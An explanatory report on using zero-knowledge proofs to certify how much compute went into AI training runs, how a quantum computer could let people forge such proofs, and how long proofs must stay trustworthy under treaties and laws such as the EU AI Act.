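# How long proofs about AI training must stay unforgeable, and when quantum computers could forge them

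## Proofs about AI training and the cryptography beneath them

Engineers measure the arithmetic used to train an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. Regulators use the total as a rough proxy for how capable, and how dangerous, a model may be. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The obvious evidence that a training run stayed under such a limit is the training data, the model's weights and the logs, but developers guard these as trade secrets. When one state has to prove compliance to another, they may be state secrets.

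A developer can use cryptography to publish a short string, called a proof, that lets anyone check that a statement about a training run is true without learning anything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance, cites such proofs as one line of work on confidential audits, alongside secure hardware. The security of the most compact proofs depends on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer would be able to solve, which would make forgery possible. A dispute about a training run may still be unresolved when such a machine exists. Whether to accept these proofs today depends on how long the claims have to hold, when the machine arrives, and what anyone can do beforehand to protect old proofs.

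### One claim, taken apart

One example of a claim about training is "this run used less than 10^25 floating-point operations". If the run trained a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), the claim can be checked with a common rule of thumb, which estimates six operations per parameter per token. That gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, so the claim is true, with the total 10% below the limit.

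The developer is the *prover*. The *verifier* is whoever checks the claim, such as a regulator, a treaty inspectorate or a journalist. The verifier sees three things: the claim, a program that reads the run's records and adds up the operations, and a *commitment*, which is a short value that fixes those records without revealing them. The developer keeps the records themselves private, and cryptographers call them the *witness*. They consist of the data and its order, the model's dimensions, the saved weights and the log of each step.

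*Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup*, by Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues, gives the general form of such a statement: a program C, given public input x and private witness w, reaches output y within T steps. Here C is the counting program, x holds the commitment and the limit, w is the records and y is the answer "under the limit". T bounds the steps of the counting program, so it can be far smaller than the 10^25 operations of the training run.

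How large T gets depends on how much the program checks. A minimal program reads the log and multiplies a few numbers, so a developer could feed it an invented log. A thorough program also checks that the weights after each step follow from the previous weights and the data, which makes a log much harder to invent but requires vastly more computation to prove. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a thorough system called ZKAudit. The trainer commits to the data and the order of training, proves the steps of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch of data), and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights. Outsiders learn the model's architecture, but not its weights or the data.

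*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes two properties that a commitment needs. It must be *hiding*, so that it reveals nothing about the records, and *binding*, so that the developer cannot later substitute different records. The simplest commitment is a hash, the fixed-length fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file of any size. A Merkle tree refines this by hashing the records piece by piece, then hashing the fingerprints in pairs, and repeating until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. The developer can then reveal one log entry and show that it belongs under the root without revealing the others.

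Now suppose the claim is false because the developer trained on 20 trillion tokens. The true total is then 1.2 × 10^25, and the committed records show it. *Soundness* is the property that a feasible prover has only a negligible chance of making the verifier accept a false claim, including this one.

A hash is far shorter than the file behind it, so countless other files share the same hash, and some of them presumably describe a smaller run. Such a file would be a witness for the false claim, even though nobody can find it. Plain soundness is therefore too weak, because it only rules out proofs of statements that have no witness. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) defines the stronger property that the claim needs, called *knowledge soundness*. It means that whenever a prover produces a valid proof, an algorithm with full access to the prover's computation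 could extract a witness from it. So a developer who produces a valid proof must hold records that match the commitment and total less than 10^25, and because the commitment is binding, those must be the records the developer originally committed to.

Both guarantees hold only against provers with limited computing power. Balan and colleagues note that a proof whose soundness depends on this limit is properly called an "argument", though they follow common usage and call it a "proof". Its soundness assumes that machines cannot do certain computations, an assumption that may fail as machines improve.

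*Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns only that the claim is true. In the example, the verifier cannot tell from the proof whether the total was 9 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^24. Groth's system has perfect zero knowledge, which means that even an observer with unlimited computing power could extract nothing about the witness from the proof.

*Succinctness* means that checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) say such proofs suit machine learning because of this asymmetry and because the verifier never needs the witness. Ben-Sasson and colleagues quote an older description of "a single reliable PC" supervising a herd of supercomputers. A regulator with modest hardware is in roughly that position relative to a frontier developer.

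### What no proof can show

The proof covers only the committed records, and the mathematics doesn't tie those records to what the chips in the data centre did. A developer who trained for four months but committed only to the last two could produce a valid proof of a true statement about those two months. ZKAudit narrows this gap because its chain of proofs starts from random weights or a public model, but the records can still leave out a lot of computation, such as abandoned trial runs or a larger model whose outputs served as training data.

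A proof about one training run also cannot rule out a second, undeclared run on other chips, however strong the cryptography.

Closing these gaps takes evidence from outside the proof. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an architecture that would track operations without double counting them. By accounting for the available compute, it would also support "negative claims" that certain operations did not happen. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for chips with built-in verification, suggests matching every publicly available model to a verified run, which would make a large unverified run unlikely. That inference is limited because a developer can keep a model to itself. To tie records to a particular model, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running parts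 of the training and comparing a hash of the resulting weights with a hash of the weights in use.

A verification regime needs measures like these whichever proofs it accepts. The choice of cryptography determines only whether people can keep trusting the arithmetic done on the committed records.

It also helps to check exactly what a proof establishes. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a proof that a committed language model reaches a stated score on texts that an auditor picks after the commitment. This is useful to an auditor, but it would not help with the running example, because a score does not reveal how many operations were used to train the model. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the proof as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

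### Two families of proof

Succinct proofs differ in the mathematical problem a forger would have to solve. *Pairing-based proofs* use elliptic curves. They include Groth's 2016 system (Groth16) and systems that use Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) commitments. *Hash-based proofs* use only hash functions, and the best-known type is the STARK of Ben-Sasson and colleagues. The table also refers to Shor's algorithm, a quantum algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994.

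| | Pairing-based proofs | Hash-based proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical assumption | Discrete logarithms are hard to find in elliptic-curve groups with a pairing (together with stronger assumptions about the same groups) | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash; for proofs sent as a single string, the hash function also behaves like a random one |
| Setup with a trapdoor? | Yes | No |
| Does Shor's algorithm apply? | Yes | No |

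In the hash-based design, the prover writes out every step of the counting program and encodes this trace with so much redundancy that one false step causes errors across a large part of the encoding. The prover then commits to the encoded trace with a Merkle tree and opens it at a few random places, where the verifier checks for errors. In a proof sent as a single string, the hash function determines these places, so the prover cannot choose ones without errors. All the randomness is public, and there is no secret to steal. Ben-Sasson and colleagues call the system "plausibly post-quantum secure", and no known quantum algorithm breaks it efficiently.

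### The discrete logarithm problem

Pairing-based proofs use elliptic curves. An elliptic curve, for this purpose, is the set of points (x, y) that solve an equation such as y^2 = x^3 + 9x + 17, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number, in this example 23. A fixed rule "adds" any two points on the curve to give a third. Adding a point P to itself repeatedly gives 2P, 3P and so on. The discrete logarithm problem is to find the multiplier, given P and some multiple of it.

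Certicom's *The Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem* sets the exercise on this very curve. With P = (16, 5) and Q = (4, 5), which number k gives kP = Q? On a curve this small one can simply list the multiples:

- 2P = (20, 20), 3P = (14, 14), 4P = (19, 20), 5P = (13, 10)
- 6P = (7, 3), 7P = (8, 7), 8P = (12, 17), 9P = (4, 5)

So k = 9. The points follow no visible order, and someone who has reached 8P = (12, 17) has no hint that the next point is the answer.

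Going forwards is quick even for huge multipliers, because repeated doubling reaches large multiples in few steps. For example, three doublings take P to 8P, and adding P gives 9P, for a total of four operations. Liang and colleagues built their prototype on a curve called BLS12-381, where multipliers have up to 77 decimal digits and going forwards takes at most about 500 operations. Going backwards on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2^127 operations with the best general methods, which is infeasible. Shor's algorithm would make going backwards feasible on a large enough quantum computer.

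From aP and bP, anyone can compute (a + b)P without knowing a or b, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute (ab)P. A pairing is a map e with e(aP, bP) = e(P, P)^(ab). It lets a verifier check a single multiplication between hidden numbers, which is enough to check a whole computation.

Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg show how this works for commitments in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*. A *setup* picks a secret number α, publishes the points P, αP, α²P and so on, and then destroys α. The developer encodes the records as a polynomial φ and uses the published points to compute φ(α)P, a single point that serves as the commitment. The developer can then prove that φ takes the value v at position i, because φ(x) − v is divisible by x − i exactly when φ(i) = v. The developer sends a point that encodes the quotient, and the verifier uses the pairing to check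 the division at the hidden α.

The check is convincing only because the developer does not know α. Anyone who knew α could make false values pass, so cryptographers call it the *trapdoor*. Setups commonly split α among many participants, so that it stays secret if at least one honest participant destroys their share. But αP is public, and anyone who can solve the discrete logarithm problem can compute α from P and αP.

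A proof system without a trapdoor can still be vulnerable to Shor's algorithm. Bulletproofs, for example, has no trapdoor but relies on discrete logarithms, and Ben-Sasson and colleagues class such systems as open to quantum attack. Several prototypes for AI training use commitments that likewise rely on discrete logarithms and have no trapdoor. They include *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an early proof of training for networks with millions of parameters, and the work of Liang and colleagues. A vendor's assurance that a system needs "no trusted setup" therefore does not mean the system is safe from quantum computers. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) rightly lists trusted setup and quantum resistance as separate criteria in its advice to auditors on choosing a proof system.

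Nobody has yet proved a frontier training run in full. Liang and colleagues call such proofs "prohibitively expensive" for models of the type now in use, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists proofs of how much computation went into a model among the field's longer-term goals. The question about pairing-based proofs is therefore what a future verification regime should accept and which precautions it should require from the first day.

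## What a quantum break does to a proof that already exists

Suppose a developer trains the model from the running example in 2027, uses 9 × 10^24 operations, and files a Groth16 proof that the total is below 10^25. Suppose also that in 2045, an arbitrary year, somebody builds a quantum computer that can solve the discrete logarithm problem on the curve behind that proof. Cryptographers call such a machine a *cryptographically relevant quantum computer* (CRQC). The developer's claim is still true, and the proof still passes the verifier's check.

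However, if the regulator finds the old proof in a file in 2045 and knows nothing else about it, the fact that it passes is no longer a reason to believe the claim. In 2027, the regulator could infer from a passing string that matching records existed, because only someone with those records could make a string that passes. By 2045, anyone who has extracted the trapdoor can make one without any records. The *break date* is the first day on which some party can forge proofs this way, whether or not anyone else knows.

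### Why stored ciphertext is different

Most warnings about quantum computers concern encryption. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, an eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it once a CRQC exists. Nobody can make the exposed content secret again, so anyone whose secrets must last for decades has to change their encryption before then.

A zero-knowledge proof has no such content to harvest, because it reveals nothing about the witness even to a quantum adversary. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, an essay from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, makes this point. *Quantum Disruption* (2025), a survey of quantum attacks on blockchains, likewise finds that the zero knowledge of Groth16 and KZG-based proofs is often statistical or perfect and survives a break of their soundness. Statistical zero knowledge means that even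 unlimited computing power would extract only a negligible amount of information. A future quantum computer would therefore not expose the trade secrets of a developer who publishes a Groth16 proof today.

If the developer also sends records to an inspector over a channel with elliptic-curve encryption, an eavesdropper can still store that traffic and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Some privacy tools built on discrete logarithms would also fail to keep their secrets. *SoK* (2026), a survey of quantum threats to stablecoins, notes that ring signatures in the cryptocurrency Monero, which hide a payer within a group, would lose both their unforgeability and their anonymity.

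a16z crypto draws a further conclusion, that any proof generated before a CRQC arrived remains trustworthy. That is right for a proof whose age is beyond dispute, but the string itself carries no date. Ivezic (2026), in *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, reports a useful distinction from the cryptologist Andreas Renz, whose analysis has not gone through peer review. Renz separates new false proofs that an old verifier still accepts from the loss of evidential weight that old, honest proofs suffer once forgeries look the same. On a working blockchain the second problem is fairly small, because the chain itself shows when it accepted each proof. Ivezic expects it to be worst for proofs that someone has kept without any such record. A proof that a developer hands to an inspectorate in confidence could easily be one of those.

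### A forgery in small numbers

The forgery is easiest to see with a KZG commitment. Kate and colleagues called the setup's secret number α, but most later writing calls it τ (tau) and the base point G. The setup publishes the points G, τG, τ²G and so on. In a toy group with only 101 points, where multipliers wrap round at 101, a secret of τ = 7 makes the published points G, 7G and 49G. In a real group, people could see the points but not the multipliers 7 and 49.

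A developer encodes its records as the polynomial φ(x) = x² − 8x + 37. Position 3 holds the number of training tokens in trillions, and φ(3) = 22. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 22 trillion tokens takes 1.32 × 10^25 operations, so this run broke the limit. The developer computes the commitment C = 49G − 8 × 7G + 37G = 30G from the published points, without knowing τ.

To open the commitment honestly, the developer divides φ(x) − 22 = x² − 8x + 15 by x − 3. The division works out exactly and gives x − 5. The proof is this quotient at x = τ, as a point: 7G − 5G = 2G. For a claimed value y at position z and a proof π, the verifier uses the pairing to check that

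e(C − yG, G) = e(π, τG − zG).

The multiplier of C, minus y, must equal the multiplier of π times (τ − z). Here 30 − 22 = 8 and 2 × (7 − 3) = 8, so the opening passes.

Now the developer wants to claim 10 trillion tokens, which would put the run at a legal 6 × 10^24 operations. Dividing φ(x) − 10 by x − 3 leaves a remainder of 12, because φ(x) − 10 = (x − 3)(x − 5) + 12. To pass the check, the developer would need the point 2G from before plus the point 12G/(τ − 3), and computing the second point requires dividing by a hidden number. Kate and colleagues base the security of their scheme on this obstacle, assuming that nobody who sees only the published points can find a number c together with the point G/(τ + c).

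For someone who knows that τ = 7 there is no obstacle. The missing point is 12G/4 = 3G, and the forged proof is 2G + 3G = 5G. There is also a direct formula for any false value y':

π = (C − y'G)/(τ − z) = (30G − 10G)/(7 − 3) = 20G/4 = 5G.

The verifier finds that 30 − 10 = 20 and 5 × 4 = 20, and accepts. "Dividing" a point by 4 means multiplying it by 76, because 4 × 76 = 304, which is 1 more than a multiple of 101. The forger can therefore work on the point C directly, without knowing that its multiplier is 30.

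The formula doesn't contain φ either, so the forger needs no records. *Polynomial Commitment Schemes*, an online tutorial, puts it in general terms: whoever knows the secret can open any commitment, at any position, to any value. In the toy group, the same commitment supports all of these openings at position 3:

| Claimed tokens (trillions) | Proof | Multiplier of C, minus the claimed value | Multiplier of the proof × (τ − z) |
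|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (true) | 2G | 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 10 (false, under the limit) | 5G | 20 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| 26 (false, further over the limit) | G | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

Only one point passes the check for each value, so someone who uses τ to open C to the true value gets the same 2G that the honest developer got, even without having seen the records.

### Groth16 comes with its own forger

Groth16 uses a different check, but the trapdoor does the same damage there because of how cryptographers define zero knowledge. A proof reveals nothing about the witness if an algorithm without the witness, called the *simulator*, could have produced strings that look just the same.

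A simulator can make passing proofs without a witness, but this doesn't destroy soundness because the simulator has an advantage over ordinary users. Groth (2017) explains in a set of lecture slides why it needs one. If anyone could run the simulator, anyone could test a claim by simulating a proof of it and checking the result. Only true claims would pass, so single-string proofs would exist only for claims that people could already decide for themselves. For claims worth proving, the simulator must therefore know something that the prover does not, which in Groth16 is the trapdoor.

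In outline, a Groth16 proof consists of three points with multipliers a, b and c, and the verifier checks that

a × b = k + c × δ,

where k depends on the claim and the setup, and δ is one of the setup's secret numbers. An honest prover uses the witness to arrive at points that satisfy this. The simulator picks a and b at random and solves for c. If k = 20 and δ = 3, it might pick a = 5 and b = 7, which gives c = (35 − 20)/3 = 5. The witness never enters the calculation, and the same steps work when the claim is false and has no witness at all. So anyone who obtains the trapdoor already has a forging program, because Groth's 2016 paper sets out the simulator in full.

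Groth16 has perfect zero knowledge, which means that simulated proofs of a true claim have exactly the same distribution as real ones. This protects the developer's secrets, but it also means that after a break, no examination of the proof string could tell the two apart.

Hash-based proofs also need a simulator. The usual one gets its advantage by choosing the hash function's outputs, which is possible only in the security argument. It uses no secret number that a thief or a quantum computer could find.

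These weaknesses affect tools that auditors can already use. Scaramuzza and colleagues class ezkl, which proves statements about machine-learning models and uses KZG, as not quantum-safe. They class the Groth16 setup in snarkjs, a general-purpose tool, the same way.

### One quantum computation, then ordinary computers

To forge digital signatures, a quantum attacker has to break each signer's key separately. A setup is a much better target because it only has to be broken once. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google's quantum computing group, calls this an *on-setup attack*. The attacker runs one quantum computation on the fixed public parameters to recover the secret behind them, and every forgery after that runs on an ordinary computer. The paper describes the result as a potentially tradable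 exploit and finds the same weakness in Groth16 as used by the cryptocurrency Zcash.

The number of possible forgers therefore depends little on the number of quantum computers. On the curve BLS12-381, τ fits into 32 bytes. The first state to build a CRQC could give τ to a favoured company, and an employee could copy or sell it.

A slow machine would also be good enough. Stealing a payment in transit takes a computer that can solve the problem within minutes, whereas a setup's parameters sit in public for years, so the attacker can take weeks. (Estimates of the machine's size are a separate matter.)

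A careful setup ceremony gives no protection against this attack. *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* explains that anyone can update a setup by multiplying the secret by a random number of their own. An ordinary attacker would need every participant's number to work out the final secret, τ, but a quantum attacker could compute it from two published points, G and τG, because it is the discrete logarithm between them.

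Reusing a setup makes an attack on it more valuable. One KZG setup can serve any program up to a maximum size, so unrelated projects often share one. Groth16 needs a separate setup for each program, but if a treaty required all developers to use one standard counting program, a single quantum computation would again undermine all their proofs.

Babbush and colleagues note that the exploit works until somebody creates a new setup. A new setup helps a live system, which can then stop accepting proofs made under the old parameters, but it doesn't help an archive, because a proof from 2027 can only pass the check with the 2027 parameters.

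A forged proof about training would also be harder to notice than a forged payment. Babbush and colleagues describe how an attacker could drain Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency deposits for privacy, without anyone noticing until the balance reached zero. Forging a statement about old training records leaves no such shortfall, so a forger could use the trapdoor for years without being detected.

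Babbush and colleagues withheld their attack circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof that they have circuits of the stated size. The proof began as a hash-based STARK, but their software's STARKs were not yet zero-knowledge, so they wrapped the result in Groth16. They concede that a quantum computer could in principle forge the final proof, but answer that no such machine exists today. That answer is good for a claim meant to persuade readers in 2026, but poor for one that a tribunal might examine decades later. A hash-based core doesn't protect a proof from quantum forgery if the outermost layer, which the verifier checks, relies on pairings, as Groth16 does.

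### Commitments that stop binding

Bulletproofs has no trapdoor but fails in almost the same way. It builds on *Pedersen commitments*, which use two fixed points, G and H, generated so that nobody learns the number h for which H = hG. To commit to the value m, the developer picks a random r and publishes mG + rH. Suppose h = 4 in the toy group. A commitment to 22 with r = 2 is 22G + 2H = 30G. But 10G + 5H is also 30G, so anyone who knows h can open the commitment as 10 instead of 22. Nobody created h as a secret that had to be destroyed, but a CRQC could compute it from G and H.

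*SoK* lists Bulletproofs and Halo-style systems, neither of which needs a trusted setup, alongside Groth16 as systems that could accept proofs of false statements after a quantum break.

The sources disagree about how much quantum computation it would take to attack Halo 2, a system that Zcash uses in a protocol called Orchard. Babbush and colleagues write that Orchard eliminated the vulnerability to on-setup attacks. According to Ivezic, Zcash's developers conclude in a specification that computing one discrete logarithm would be enough to attack Orchard. The developers' account looks more plausible, since Halo 2 relies on fixed public points much as Pedersen commitments do, and Babbush and colleagues count Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs as open to on-setup attacks. A regime that keeps evidence for decades should probably assume that one discrete logarithm is enough.

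Binding matters separately from soundness because the commitment ties a proof to a particular set of records. A KZG commitment fixes only the value of the polynomial at τ. In the toy example, φ(x) = x² − 8x + 37 and 5x − 5 both equal 30 at x = 7, but at position 3 the first equals 22 and the second equals 10. A developer who knows τ could therefore alter the log as it liked, adjust one filler entry until the value at τ matched the original, and give inspectors a complete false set of records that fits the original commitment. An outsider who has τ but not the records can forge individual openings. To produce a complete false set, the outsider would also have to compute the logarithm of C, which takes another quantum computation for each commitment.

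Replacing the proof system later does not repair a commitment that has stopped binding. The developers of Zcash faced this problem when they planned for a quantum break. Ivezic reports that, according to their specification, an attacker could forge and spend coins that were never in the hash tree, even with a quantum-safe proof system and a rebuilt tree, because the commitment inside each coin record relies on discrete logarithms. The developers had to change the format of the records.

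*ElGamal commitments* also use elliptic curves, but a quantum attack on them reveals the committed value without letting anyone change it. Babbush and colleagues describe how the cryptocurrency Litecoin kept the option of switching its private payments from Pedersen to ElGamal commitments, which would protect the money supply but give up privacy. *Polynomial Commitment Schemes* points out that no scheme can guarantee both secrecy and binding against an attacker with unlimited computing power, so at least one must depend on a problem that is hard to solve. A developer with trade secrets would rather protect secrecy, while an inspector who wants fixed records would rather protect binding.

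In practice, a salted hash (the hash of the records together with a random string) avoids the choice between hiding and binding, because no known quantum algorithm efficiently breaks either property. *SoK* finds that hash-based commitments with 256-bit parameters keep a margin of safety against quantum attack. A regime could accept pairing-based proofs and still require developers to commit to their records with a hash. After a quantum break, the proofs would no longer be reliable evidence, but each commitment would still bind the developer to one set of records.

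### Three disputes

How much any of this matters depends on who is trying to convince whom.

Suppose inspectors open an investigation in 2045 into the developer whose 2027 run used 1.32 × 10^25 operations, and the developer produces a proof of compliance that it says dates from 2027. The inspectors need *soundness on the day somebody made the proof*. A proof made in 2027 would show that the claim is true, because soundness still held then, but one made last week would show nothing, and the inspectors have only the developer's word for the date. A hash commitment that the developer registered in 2027 isn't enough on its own, since a Groth16 simulator can produce a proof of a false statement about a genuine hash. The commitment becomes useful if the inspectors refuse the proof and ask for the records instead. Alternatively, they could refuse every pairing-based proof that first surfaces after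 the break date, provided they know that date.

In another case, a state has complied, but a rival intelligence service publishes a proof that the state's committed records show 26 trillion tokens. Before the break, such a proof would have been very damaging. Knowledge soundness meant that whoever made it must have held records matching the state's commitment, so people would reasonably have inferred a leak. After the break, the service can forge the proof with only τ and the public commitment, as in the last row of the table.

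The state's defence depends on whether its commitment is still *binding*, meaning that it can be opened to only one value. Accuser and accused can both open a KZG commitment to any value, so the state's rebuttal would prove no more than the accusation. If the state used a hash instead, it can open the relevant entry, and no other entry will match the commitment. But doing so may reveal information that the proof was supposed to keep private, even though the zero knowledge is unbroken. The service might also invent a commitment and attach a forged signature, since the same algorithm breaks ordinary elliptic-curve signatures. The state would then need a reliable public record of the commitments it had actually published.

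Both kinds of forgery work best while the quantum computer is secret and everyone still trusts the proofs. Once its owner announces it or someone else finds out, few people will believe forged proofs, and it will also be easy to dismiss honest ones.

A developer who complied can show its proof from 2027, but an opponent can reply that anyone with the trapdoor τ could have made it. The opponent doesn't need a quantum computer to say this, and might be believed before one exists. Babbush and colleagues worry that unfounded estimates of quantum progress could undermine confidence in cryptocurrencies, and a credible rumour that some government had obtained τ could do the same to proofs about training. Soundness and zero knowledge can't help the developer, because a forged proof of its true claim would look exactly like the real one. It needs evidence from outside the proof, either a record that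 the proof existed before the break date, or the original records and a binding commitment, from which it can prove the claim again with a system that is still secure. A rule against proofs that surface after the break date would stop the violator, but it would also shut out an honest developer who had kept its proof private and has neither kind of evidence.

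## How long a claim about a training run can stay in dispute

Forging a proof with a quantum computer matters only while somebody still relies on that proof. The *required life* of a proof is the time from when the prover makes it until nobody needs to rely on it. A regulator can accept a pairing-based proof with a required life of a few months without thinking much about quantum computers, but has to weigh a required life of several decades against the break date.

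The developer in the running example, whose 2027 run used 9 × 10^24 operations, could use such proofs for four purposes. It could seek permission to start a run, fill in a quarterly declaration, keep a proof on file in case of legal action, or contribute to a historical account of all the compute its country has used for AI. All four use the same cryptography, but the time a proof must stay unforgeable ranges from a few weeks to a period with no fixed end.

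### What states would want to certify

No agreement between states yet limits training compute, and the accord that American AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Research on verification is therefore the best guide to the claims a future regime would certify.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists rules that states might adopt. Developers might have to disclose every frontier model and the compute behind it, test models at regular intervals of training compute, or stop developing a model while it poses unmanageable risks. In each case, organisations would declare their large computing clusters and what they used them for, and inspectors would check that the declarations were accurate and complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines a rule closer to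 the running example, under which no training run may exceed an agreed number of operations. Data-centre operators would keep a registry of training transcripts, containing the saved weights, data and settings needed to repeat a run.

Neither proposal relies much on cryptographic proofs. The RAND paper describes six layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It mentions succinct proofs only in its review of related work, where it objects that existing systems reveal the model's architecture and are far too slow. For a 13-billion-parameter model on the same type of chip, ordinary software produced 668 tokens per second, while the proof system needed 803 seconds per token, making it about 500,000 times slower. That figure is for running a model, but if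 training had the same overhead, proving a 90-day run on the chips that performed it would take more than 120,000 years.

The estimate dates from early 2025 and is based on one system, so it may soon be outdated. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes newer systems that prove a whole generated text at once, instead of repeating the work for each token. For training, a prover can fold the proofs of individual steps into a single certificate for the entire run. That certificate would be easy to archive, but the whole claim would then depend on one string.

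Both proposals rely heavily on re-running random segments of a declared run in a data centre that both sides trust, rather than on proofs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "zero-knowledge" because the trusted centre would report only whether the declaration was correct. Guards and network restrictions would provide the secrecy, with no mathematical guarantee.

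This kind of evidence also loses value over time. Re-running requires the old checkpoints and data, and chips that reproduce the original arithmetic closely enough. If those chips no longer exist, inspectors could translate the code for newer ones or emulate the old ones, but an expert interviewed by the RAND researchers estimated that emulating an AI chip costs around 10,000 times as much as using a real one. Chips could also sign certificates of their own work, but if they use elliptic-curve signatures, anyone with a quantum computer that can break a pairing-based proof could also forge the certificates. Employees who remember the run will eventually retire or die. A proof of a few hundred bytes is much easier to keep, so the people running a regime that uses proofs will be tempted to treat them as the permanent record.

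A permanent record must also define exactly what it certifies. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run's total depends on whether the repeats are counted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run that an operator declares as 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. With the same overhead, the run in this report's example, which the rule of thumb puts at 9 × 10^24 operations, would come to 1.35 × 10^25, above the limit. Someone who reopens the file in 2045 may not know which count the limit refers to, even if everyone involved in 2027 did. No proof system can settle that dispute unless the claim states the counting rule.

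### One-off permissions

Whether a training run may start is settled quickly. The regulator checks the proof when it arrives and makes a decision, and then the run can begin. No proof can cover a run that hasn't happened yet, so the claim would have to be about the plan (a committed model size and number of tokens that together stay under the limit) or an earlier model (a passing score on a safety test, for example).

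*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses ways to build such permissions into hardware. A regulator could approve each workload separately, or license chips for a certain period or amount of compute and renew the licence if snapshots of the chips' memory matched the declared registry. With a three-month licence, a supporting proof would have to stay unforgeable for roughly three months plus the time the regulator takes to check it. The EU's AI Act has a comparable step, but it requires notification rather than permission. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the 10^25 threshold or it becomes clear that it will.

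However, someone may later allege that the developer obtained its permission with a false proof. The old proof then becomes evidence in a legal case and must stay unforgeable for much longer. A regulator can reduce this problem by checking the proof on receipt and recording that it did so, so that later readers can rely on its record. This works well within one country, but a rival state has little reason to trust the developer's own government. An international regime would therefore need a joint inspectorate to keep the record.

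### Periodic declarations

The RAND researchers imagine that organisations would submit declarations every few months, or even every few days, depending on how much the parties are willing to spend. The slower pace has some precedent. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged updated figures on their forces every six months.

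A declaration has to stay unforgeable at least until inspectors have finished with it, which can take a while if they find something odd. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes responses that escalate from requests for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive inspections and, in extreme cases, a demand that the state switch off some of its clusters. One to two years seems a reasonable allowance for this process. The paper also warns that a state could split a large violation into several small, ambiguous ones. To spot that pattern, inspectors need to be able to trust older declarations as well.

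How far back inspectors must go depends on what the organisation declared. If they doubt last year's figure for the number of chips in a data centre, they can count the chips again. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responds to some ambiguous findings this way, by taking a new physical inventory of a nuclear facility, though this is slow and expensive. If the organisation instead declared how many operations its chips had performed, inspectors cannot count those operations again.

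Cumulative totals make this worse. Suppose a developer declares in March that a model has used 6 × 10^24 operations so far, and in June that it has used another 3 × 10^24. The June total of 9 × 10^24 is right only if the March figure was right. In a long chain of such declarations, the oldest must therefore stay unforgeable for as long as inspectors rely on the latest total. States could avoid the problem by instead capping the total computing power that a state owns. According to the RAND paper, such a cap would need no claims about how anyone had used that computing power.

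Arms control treaties suggest an upper bound on how long a declaration that stands alone can stay in dispute. START I ran for 15 years, from 1994 to 2009. New START had a ten-year term with one possible five-year extension, and it ended in February 2026. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had no end date, but its inspections stopped after 13 years. If either party can reopen any declaration while the treaty is in force, a proof from the first year may have to last about 15 years.

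### Legal records

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations. A provider from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it, and Article 54 requires the representative to keep this documentation available for ten years after the model goes on the market. Article 18 sets the same period for providers of high-risk AI systems. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to keep previous versions of their documentation for ten years.

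American state laws set retention periods that are shorter or more open-ended. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, lets developers redact the documents they publish but requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol for as long as the model was in deployment, plus five years. Under that version, a developer that kept a model in deployment for 15 years would have had to keep the copy for 20 years. New York has since amended the Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

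These periods govern how long a company keeps documents, while limitation periods set how long someone has to bring a case. For civil penalties under US federal law the general limit is five years, and the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the period starts at the violation, even if the regulator discovers it later. The EU's new product liability directive, which treats software as a product, generally ends a manufacturer's liability ten years after it puts the product on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A court hearing such a case would probably care less about total compute than about the data and methods used to make the model, but proofs can cover those too.

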